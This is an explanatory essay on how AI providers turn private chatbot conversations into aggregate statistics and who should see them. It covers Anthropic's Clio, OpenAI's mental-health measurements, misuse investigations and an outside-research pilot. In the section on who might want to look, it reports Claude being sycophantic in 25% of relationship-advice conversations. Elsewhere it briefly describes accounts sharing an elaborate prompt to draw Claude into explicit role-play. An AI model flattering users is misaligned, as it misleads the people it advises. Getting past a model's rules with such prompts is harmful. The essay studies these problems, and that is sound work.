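# Who Should See Aggregate Insights from People's Conversations with AI Systems

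## How private conversations become aggregate statistics

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of what people type into them. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use language models to read large samples of these records, sort the conversations by topic or behaviour, and count how many fall into each group. The result is an aggregate insight, a statement about a group of conversations that does not include any of the conversations themselves. It usually gives a short description of the group and its share of use.

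In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that the figure is uncertain. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in how they are measured changes the estimate a lot, and a detector sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag some people who are in no danger.

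OpenAI's safety staff used measurements of this kind to change how the model responds to people in distress, which is hard to object to. It is less clear whether a health ministry should have had the figure sooner, whether outside researchers should be able to check it, or whether an employer should be able to order the same count for its own workforce. The answers depend a good deal on how such a figure is produced, because the process generates more than the final percentage.

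The most fully documented process is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system down to the wording of the prompts. Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights by the time it published *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

### Why counting words was not enough

Search engines have published totals of this kind for years, and Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which charts the popularity of search terms. A search query is a few words long, though. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a study of tracking software on chatbot sites, points out that chatbot users describe symptoms, ask for legal advice and explain their circumstances over many messages. In a survey reported in DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026),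 a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with what OpenAI measured.

Keyword counts work poorly on material like this. A search for words about suicide would miss "they'd all be better off without me" but might count a student's messages about a *Hamlet* essay. Analysts also have to choose the words in advance, in every language, so they find only what they already thought to look for. Human readers would understand the messages, but Claude's users alone were sending millions a day in 2024, some are distressing to read, and the aim was to keep staff out of private conversations.

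A language model can read large numbers of conversations for meaning at low cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running 100,000 conversations through Clio would cost $48.81. They also found coordinated abuse in formats that text-matching software would have missed. Clio grouped those conversations because they contained the same request.

### One conversation, step by step

Dana Whitlock, an invented user, decorates cakes at Harbour Lane Bakery in a town of 4,000 people. She asks Claude for a resignation letter to the owner, Luis. She is eleven weeks pregnant, has told nobody at work, and doesn't want the letter to mention the pregnancy. Later in the same chat, she asks how long buttercream keeps.

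Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For their general study of usage, Tamkin and colleagues sampled one million conversations from one week in October 2024, all from the free and individual paid versions of Claude's website. Suppose Dana's conversation is among them.

The next step is to answer a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many messages the conversation contains. Claude answers the others, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" For open-ended questions like that one, Anthropic instructs Claude to reply in at most two sentences and to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and every other proper noun. For Dana's conversation, Claude might answer, "The user's overall request is to draft a resignation letter that does not mention a pregnancy." This leaves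 out her name, Luis, the bakery and the town. It also leaves out the buttercream, because a summary of the overall request has no room for it. It still includes the pregnancy, the most sensitive detail in the chat, because the instruction concerns identity and the pregnancy is not a name or a place.

Models do not always follow the instruction, either. In one worked example from Tamkin and colleagues, the summary of a question about a video game still includes the game's title, although it is a proper noun. The example comes from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The game's title doesn't identify anyone, but the name of Dana's bakery could be left in a summary in the same way, which is why there are further steps.

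Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A separate, smaller model computes the 768 numbers in each list. They work like coordinates on a map, but in a space with many more dimensions, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Dana's summary lands near "write a two-week notice to a manager", though the two share hardly any words, and far from "repair a dishwasher". Clio embeds only the summary, so Dana's own phrasing has no further influence on the result.

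Software groups the points into clusters, a cluster being a set of conversations judged similar. The method is k-means, a standard algorithm that dates from the 1950s. It starts with k provisional centres, where k is a number the analyst picks. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points it has just received, and repeats both moves until the assignments stop changing. In symbols, it tries to make

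Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

as small as it can, where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and m(i) is the centre of the cluster that conversation i belongs to. No round can raise that sum, so the process settles, though not always on the best grouping available. Anthropic does not disclose k, because the value would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it showed up as a cluster of its own.

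Each conversation is assigned to exactly one cluster, and the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps. Dana's chat could be grouped with other resignation letters or with other questions about pregnancy and work, depending on where the algorithm places the cluster centres. In this example, it joins the resignation letters.

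To name the cluster, Clio gives Claude 50 summaries picked at random from inside it and 50 from just outside, and has Claude write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fits the first batch and excludes the second. Anthropic again tells Claude to include nothing private. Claude might name the cluster "Write resignation letters and plan departures from jobs". Even if Dana's summary was among the 50 from inside the cluster, Claude will almost certainly leave out her pregnancy, because the other 49 summaries lack that detail.

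Clio next discards any cluster below the minimum cluster size, a threshold it applies separately to the number of conversations and the number of accounts. Otherwise, one person with several hundred chats about the same lawsuit could fill a cluster alone. The practice has changed slightly since 2024. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes merging some undersized clusters with others as well as dropping them. Resignation letters are common, so Dana's cluster stays.

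Last comes a privacy check, in which Claude reads each cluster's name and description and scores them from 1 to 5:

- 1: the text could single out a person or a handful of people
- 2: it could identify a particular company, school or community
- 3: it narrows the field to a few thousand people
- 4: it is mostly general, and identifying anyone would take a lot of outside context
- 5: it contains no identifying detail

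Anthropic counts 3 and above as acceptable. Dana's original message would score 1, and her cluster's description would score 5. The scale measures whether a reader could work out who is involved, not how intimate the subject is. One of the sample texts Anthropic gives the model is about a user's severe suicidal thoughts, and its correct score is 5 because it doesn't identify anyone.

The system sorts the surviving clusters, which can number in the thousands, into broader categories so that an analyst can browse from the general to the specific. Dana's conversation remains only as one unit in a count. The analyst can see that some fraction of a percent of conversations were about resignation letters, and perhaps what share of those were in English.

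Tamkin and colleagues used several imperfect layers of privacy protection, then measured how much private information got through. These layers do not provide a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. The researchers found such guarantees difficult to apply to free-text descriptions.

### How Anthropic tested it

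People often cite two results from the 2024 paper. Clio recovered known topics with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the clusters. Both are real measurements, but each shows less than it seems to.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote down 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude invent subtopics and then write 19,476 chats, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It chose the correct category for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. They attributed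 the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write and describe such material, and partly to overlapping categories.

The 94% is the rate at which Clio put a chat under the right one of 20 broad headings. It doesn't measure whether "write resignation letters" was the right fine-grained cluster for Dana. The score was probably also higher because Claude wrote the chats it then sorted, and because each chat came from a single subtopic, whereas a person may ask about both resignation letters and buttercream in one chat.

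Manual checks on real conversations give some evidence of Clio's accuracy. Raters compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the failures involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster. These figures all concern topics. The 2024 tests did not cover facets that require Claude to judge a user's emotional state or a model's behaviour, and Anthropic has since cautioned against citing the figures for those facets.

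The privacy audit used the same 1-to-5 scale at three points in the process. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a specific organisation. After the summary step, about 1.5% scored that low. Almost all the finished cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The first instruction to leave out personal details therefore removed most of the identifying material, and grouping removed the rest.

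A prompted Claude model did the scoring. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues built a set of 1,237 descriptions, about half real clusters and half real clusters with fictional private details added. The model classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that it catches details such as names and addresses, but weaker evidence that it catches kinds of detail the researchers didn't think to add. The same model is also Clio's final filter, so the filter and the audit would both miss whatever it tends to overlook. Later attackers and outside auditors tried to identify people, which nobody did in this test.

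### Raw text, labels and totals

"Access to the data" can mean three quite different things.

Raw text is the conversation itself, with Dana's name and the bakery's in it.

Per-conversation labels are the answers to the facets. Dana's would form one row in a table: resignation letter, pregnancy not to be mentioned, English, eight messages, concern score 1 out of 5. The row doesn't include her name, but it describes a single chat, and anyone with the key can trace it to an account.

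Group totals are the names and sizes of the clusters.

Clio has to label individual conversations before it can produce totals. Measuring the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, for example, requires classifying each conversation, which creates at least a temporary list of those that show such signs. A promise to publish only totals therefore does not specify who can see the labels or for how long.

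Anthropic's own practice covers all three. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees using Clio for research work from aggregate patterns and have no access to raw conversations. The safety version omits the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. In a case described by Tamkin and colleagues, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke a rule. The aggregate results revealed the pattern, but Anthropic needed to identify the accounts to remove them.

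Some employers can see more than aggregate statistics. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a feature of its Enterprise plan that lets an administrator open a category of work and read a one-paragraph summary of each session in it. The report shows "User" in place of a name unless the organisation has allowed viewers to reveal names. Sessions that Claude identifies as touching on health, family or certain other subjects get no summary. If Dana had written from such an account, her privacy at work would have depended on Claude identifying that her request for a resignation letter was also about a pregnancy.

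### Who might want to look

Seven groups have some claim to see the results, or at least some use for them.

- A provider's safety staff want to find misuse and dangerous behaviour by the model, including kinds they had not anticipated, and to trace it to accounts when they need to act.
- Product staff want to know where the assistant serves people badly so that they can fix it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, in 25% of conversations seeking advice about relationships, and that the company used the finding to train its next models.
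- Deployers, the organisations that put an assistant in front of people, want to know what their staff or customers do with it, what that costs and where it goes wrong.
- Researchers outside the companies want to put their own questions to real usage data. Three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, did so in a 2026 pilot in which, as Anthropic describes it, they saw only categories and percentages.
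- Governments want evidence of harm, and sometimes evidence against a company. In June 2026 several US states served OpenAI with a subpoena in an investigation of user safety, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A source in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* listed advertising, effects on users and the handling of health data among its subjects.
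- The public wants to know what a technology that hundreds of millions of people use is doing to work, to health and to politics, and depends on the providers for most of what it can learn.
- Users want good answers, and want what they confide to go no further than they intended. Some would also like to see the labels on their own conversations.

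## The case for the provider's safety staff

A provider's safety staff have the most practical claim to see the results because they can close an account, repair a filter or have the model retrained, and nobody outside the company can. They also need more detail than anyone else. A researcher can work with the share of conversations that are about resignation letters, but someone trying to shut down a spam network needs to know which accounts are in it and sometimes has to read their conversations.

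This need for detail is also a good reason to keep other people out. The provider already holds the raw text, so letting a few employees read part of it creates no new copy, but sending it to an outside viewer would. An abuser who learned how the staff search, including how many similar requests draw attention, could stay just under that number. An employer or advertiser with the same records could do little to make the model safer but could do a lot of harm to the people in them. The argument holds for raw text and for labels on single conversations, but it is much weaker for totals. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal planning without revealing anyone's conversation.

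### Abuse that no single message reveals

Suppose a florist asks Claude for search-engine keywords about wedding flowers, and a spam operation has 300 accounts send much the same request. A filter that reads each conversation separately has to block all of these requests or none, because they are so similar. Seeing that hundreds of accounts made similar requests in the same week would expose the operation, but no single message shows that pattern.

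Grouping makes the pattern visible because the 300 requests land in one cluster even if the operation varies the wording. That cluster is far bigger than ordinary demand for such keywords would explain, so an analyst who sees it can investigate the reason.

The search-engine network that Tamkin and colleagues found was of this kind. They also describe a large cluster in which many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The explicit content itself broke Anthropic's rules, but the company generally doesn't close an account over one violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In another case, investigators traced heavy traffic from several accounts to people who were reselling access to Claude without permission.

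The florist is still in the cluster with the spammers, though, so Tamkin and colleagues treat a cluster as a lead to follow up. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on one, and designated staff read the flagged conversations first. The method can also miss misuse. If someone splits a job between several companies' models, each provider sees only a harmless-looking piece, and a single conversation, however dangerous, doesn't form a pattern.

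### Launches and elections

Clustering also helps when the staff don't know what they are looking for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. Its staff had attacked the model to find weaknesses, but they expected to have missed some. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio over a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and safety staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against accounts. The paper describes the outcome only in general terms, so it is hard to tell how much Clio found that a filter would have missed.

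Anthropic first used Clio for an election in the same year, when its safety staff were looking for large-scale deception. Claude selected conversations about US politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and the staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led the staff to run Clio again, read some conversations manually and close accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which was legal but against the company's rules. As written, those rules also prohibited a volunteer from drafting a leaflet for a candidate.

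Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations in one recent week, which staff analysed with Anthropic Insights, the renamed Clio. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002%.

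That last share is about five conversations if the whole sample was American, and fewer if it also covered other countries, so one or two more would have changed the rate noticeably. It also counts conversations individually, so it probably has the same weakness as a filter that reads them one at a time. A propaganda outfit that asked for 50 plausible news articles about a foreign minister might not have added to the share at all.

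Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, published in December 2026, reported that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. It also reported that misuse had remained rare. Another finding was more useful to Anthropic's staff, and a search for rule-breakers would not have revealed it. People mostly wanted information, such as how to register, but in low-profile contests like judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. A mistaken or slanted answer could do more harm in those contests because voters have fewer other sources.

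### Finding the filters' mistakes

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Although a single wrong flag looks like a fluke, a cluster of them points to a fault that someone can fix.

To look for such clusters, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. The useful clusters were those where one measure was high and the other low.

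Some groups of conversations had low concern scores but many flags. The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because the personal details in them made the requests look like attempts to track someone down. If Dana had asked for help with her CV after her resignation letter, she might have triggered a filter meant to catch stalkers. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

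Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests that the classifiers missed.

This is the most persuasive of the paper's safety uses, because it helps people the system wrongly suspected as well as catching people it overlooked. But it treats the concern score as the truth, and another Claude model produced that score. If the model and the classifiers both miss a harm, the cluster looks fine on both measures and nobody investigates.

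### From a cluster back to an account

None of this enforcement would work if safety staff saw only what researchers see. Safety runs have no minimum cluster size, so a cluster could in principle contain only Dana's conversation, and an authorised employee could trace it to her account.

Safety runs also cover more people than the usage figures in the 2024 paper, which exclude business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio on some of the traffic that businesses send through its API, which connects their software to Claude. These runs exclude organisations with agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their conversations, and would also exclude customers who held their own records.

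Anthropic controls tracing by restricting who can see the linked results and who can read conversations. Only designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read a conversation, and only in a secure environment after it has been flagged as breaking the rules. Anthropic also limits how much data the system collects and how long that data is kept.

Anthropic's researchers see only aggregates, but its safety team can use the clusters as an index to find individual conversations. This still protects most users, because the index lets staff leave nearly every conversation unopened, whereas without it they would have to read conversations at random or search them by keyword. But the protection depends on rules about who may use the index and for what, and Anthropic can change those rules. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography among their safeguards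 against misuse, yet the October 2026 election figures were for the United States. Counting one country's political conversations is a mild use, but it shows that the company can drop a limit users might have relied on when it has a good reason.

### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

The largest published case of harm discovery, OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, was not about abuse. The company's staff already knew what they wanted to find. They wrote detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The staff then measured how often such conversations occurred in real use and how often the model's replies fell short, changed the model, and measured again.

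| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

Some users appear in more than one row. The last two columns measure different things. The declines in real use are relative to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations.

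Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted OpenAI's 0.07% figure into about 560,000 people a week and described them as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. But OpenAI had measured possible signs of an emergency in what people wrote, and people who show those signs may be asking for something else, such as a business plan during a manic episode.

The measurements led to changes in the product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the main update of the model to October 3, 2025. The company also expanded its referrals to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians helped, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over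 1,800 of the models' replies. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely any of these improvements can be measured.

This is the best evidence that a provider needs to measure distress in real conversations. Tests written in advance can show how a model handles a hard case, but not how many people are in one. Improving the replies did not require anyone to know who the users were, so the ability to trace results to accounts, which the spam cases depended on, had no obvious use here.

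### What investigators had to read

Both companies also publish threat reports describing the people and groups they have banned. These cases show fairly clearly when looking at traffic in bulk is enough and when someone has to follow particular accounts.

Bulk analysis works best against large, repetitive operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributes the largest to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Much of it concerned software engineering, which many paying customers also use Claude for. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, because when Anthropic closed one pool of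 nearly 5,000, the traffic moved to another. The company now looks for irregular patterns in metadata, the records about an account rather than the text of its chats, and tries to attribute whole networks to an organisation before acting.

Influence operations are smaller, and their messages look more like everyone else's. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Plenty of Americans hold that view and may well have asked ChatGPT to help them express it. Clustering conversations by topic would have grouped those Americans with the operation. Only evidence about the accounts, such as where they came from and whether they worked together, could tell them apart.

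Sometimes an investigation leads to evidence outside the chat records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. The operators had worked to hide where they were from.

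The clearest example came in October, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operatives had been using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those updates shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A topic cluster would have grouped them with countless other people's routine progress reports, so someone had to read the updates themselves to find what they revealed.

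One of those campaigns ran a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI found that much of the centre's published material was original work by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Software that looked for machine-written text would not have flagged most of it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets.

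Investigation can also come before aggregate analysis. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Staff then wrote up what each had done and looked for patterns across them, which Anthropic used to update its classifiers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights that 67.3% of the accounts, about 560, had used AI to write malware. That percentage covers only attackers who were caught, and those who weren't may behave differently.

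Reading chats this way intrudes on privacy in a way that aggregate figures do not. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, Anthropic learned what some of those customers were doing. One, whom it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Another was an engineer whose requests exposed live credentials from several large companies. Neither had chosen to use Claude or had any reason to think that Anthropic would see their work, and both now appear, unnamed, in a public report. A research run of Clio would have discarded any cluster that small. The report's purpose justifies much of this intrusion, since the person in the camera footage was being watched too. Still, of the processes described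 so far, only a safety investigation involves a company routinely reading individuals' chats, publishing some of what it learns, and sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies.

### When a company watches itself

The case above assumes that the safety staff act on what they find, but a provider may not want to. Fixing a problem costs money, and a measurement of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation like the one the US states opened into OpenAI. The provider also decides which harms to count, how to define them and whether to publish the results. OpenAI's reductions of 65% to 80%, for example, were in replies that departed from its own guides. Readers can't count the conversations themselves to check Anthropic's report that election misuse remained rare.

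Reports of successful catches are incomplete evidence because they leave out whatever got through. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Further tests in October, the month OpenAI announced its Russian and Iranian bans, also found significant flaws.

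A company might also monitor some topics too closely. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned in June were spreading a complaint about data centres, which OpenAI depends on. The ban may have been deserved, but a firm that can trace criticism of its industry to individual accounts has a conflict of interest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it looks as hard for covert campaigns that support its interests.

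Defenders of the safety team can point out that providers do publish unwelcome results. OpenAI published its results even though it must have expected headlines like the one in Windows Central. Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 31% of one worrying cluster. These disclosures are evidence of good faith, but they were voluntary, and either company could stop making them.

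If a company neglects problems, somebody should check its work, but that doesn't usually require the ability to trace accounts. The Brennan Center found flaws in the chatbots by testing them directly, without seeing any user's conversation. Letting more people open private chats would make those chats less private and wouldn't oblige the company to act. An outside check on the totals, and on what the company did about them, would better address the neglect.

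Some of that checking is already possible. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released through its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. It found that Americans go to Claude for political information more than for recommendations, and do so more often near elections. This agrees with Anthropic's account, but Anthropic supplied the data, so the agreement doesn't rule out mistakes in how the company sampled or labelled the conversations. To test the 0.002% figure, someone outside the company would have to sample conversations and repeat the count.

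## The case for independent researchers and the public

Researchers who only check a company's figures are limited to the questions the company chose. OpenAI chose to measure emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and Anthropic chose to measure election misuse. Neither company has to study whether people learn anything from its assistant, or how often the assistant wastes their time. A few companies hold most of the records of real use, so a question that doesn't interest them usually goes unanswered. The argument for outside researchers is that oversight needs people who can use these records to answer their own questions and publish the results even if the company dislikes them.

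Anthropic accepts this argument. In its account of the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, it describes two unsatisfactory options for outsiders. They can read the companies' own analyses, which reflect real use but often address questions the companies chose. They can also study public collections such as WildChat, which are available in full but contain more casual use than ordinary traffic does.

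Researchers can also recruit people and study what they do. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment on how people ask a chatbot subjective personal questions. Participants asked such questions more when their conversation partner was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human". The researchers could analyse the conversations, but people in an experiment may not ask what they would ask at home. In software, the method is becoming harder to use. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were declining to join its trial of AI coding tools because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing those developers probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

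Company researchers already publish some unwelcome figures and sometimes choose awkward subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort people's picture of reality or lead them to act against their own values. McCain also co-wrote the Clio paper, so insiders can evidently ask hard questions. But readers still can't tell which studies a company never started, or started and dropped.

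### How the pilot worked

Anthropic began working with three outside groups in February 2026 and published early results on August 26. It believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab wanted to know how people divide work with Claude. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab asked how people feel while using it. METR wanted to estimate how much time programmers save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

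Each team wrote a proposal and its own questions, or facets. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put them into a form the software could handle. Anthropic describes this help as technical, and says it assessed the proposals for legal risk without steering them towards flattering results.

The teams then tried their questions on WildChat, because they would never be able to read Claude conversations to check the labels. For each facet, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the labels with a Claude model's. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels matched only 56% of the time at first, and that the team rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100%. The final figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team tested the questions on the same few conversations that had guided the rewriting.

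A larger trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether each question produced a spread of answers. The measure was normalised entropy:

H / log K, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the share of conversations that received answer k. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. Stanford's question about the stakes of a task scored 0.75. But labels assigned by rolling dice would score close to 1. The trial could therefore expose a question that gave every conversation the same answer, but it couldn't show that the labels were correct.

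The teams had a last chance to revise their questions before they went to Anthropic's legal and privacy staff. Anthropic then ran each team's questions on a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from ordinary Claude chats, and METR's came from Claude Code. Anthropic timed METR's sample to span the release of a new model so that METR could compare use before and after.

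Anthropic staff read every cluster's name and description before passing the results to the Stanford team. The team received 891 clusters, each with its size, a description and a breakdown of how its conversations scored on the other questions. Those breakdowns let the team compare, for example, the lengths of high-stakes and trivial conversations without seeing the conversations themselves.

The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up, which Anthropic reviewed for accuracy. In August, Anthropic released the results to the public exactly as the teams had received them, after privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify anyone in them. The release is small, at 2,077 rows according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a review of the pilot by the privacy vendor Captain Compliance.

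### What Stanford found

Shao and colleagues published their full paper in November. Their best-known result is about the stakes of the work people bring to Claude. For each conversation, Claude considered how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. It then rated the stakes at one of four levels, or marked the conversation as having no task to assess.

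| Level | Examples Claude was given | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | personal notes, throwaway code | 20% |
| Operational | internal documentation, a draft for a team | 24% |
| Consequential | a delicate email to a client, a budget forecast | 44% |
| High-stakes | a regulatory filing, a contract with legal liability | 12% |

The top two levels add up to 56%, which Anthropic summarised as "over half of Claude conversations" under a heading about high-stakes work. But 34% of the conversations had no task to assess, so the top two levels make up about 37% of all conversations, and only about 8% were high-stakes. Dana's resignation letter would probably count as consequential, since it is hard to take back and goes to someone else. The result is still interesting because earlier research suggested that people mostly hand over work they aren't accountable for.

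Outsiders make this kind of mistake too. The Stanford paper's abstract reports that Claude actively taught in 67% of conversations, but that figure excludes the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. The share of all conversations is about 47%. Readers can make this correction because the paper gives the underlying counts.

People led the work and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude did most or all of the work in 18%, but that share was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues also found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in half of all conversations. They traced 39% of those cases to Claude alone, mostly to things it couldn't do or had made up. Another 19% came from the user alone, and in 42% a vague request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse. Shao and colleagues published these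 figures even though Anthropic would presumably have preferred less of the friction to be traced to Claude.

Some of the findings concern policy more than product design. Across 19 countries, Claude taught at much the same rate. But in countries whose governments scored higher on an AI readiness index, people more often asked for explanations (a correlation of 0.54) and less often accepted the output as it was. The sample is small, and Claude's users in a country may be quite unlike its population, but a ministry of education would want to know whether the pattern is real.

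One result shows how hard it can be to interpret aggregate figures when nobody may read the conversations behind them. As the stakes rose from consequential to high, the share of people who reworked Claude's output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues write, when presenting these figures, that people scrutinise the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but in their conclusion they worry that the same shift may weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most". Someone who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract might be checking the contract or about to sign it. A few dozen transcripts would probably show which is more common, but the team couldn't see any.

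### Early results from Oxford and METR

Neither Oxford nor METR appears to have published its full paper by early December 2026, and METR's home page listed no study of Claude Code usage. So far, their results appear in short summaries in Anthropic's August post, which marks them as preliminary.

The Oxford team found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and engaged more intellectually when it was eccentric. The team also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These correlations don't show what causes what, since a cheerful user may draw warmth out of Claude. Another limitation is that Claude itself judged everyone's mood from the text.

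Before the pilot, METR (2026) had tried its method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that with the time people actually spent. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. Seven people at an AI evaluation group are not typical programmers, and the pilot let METR apply a similar comparison to consumer users. The pilot's early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

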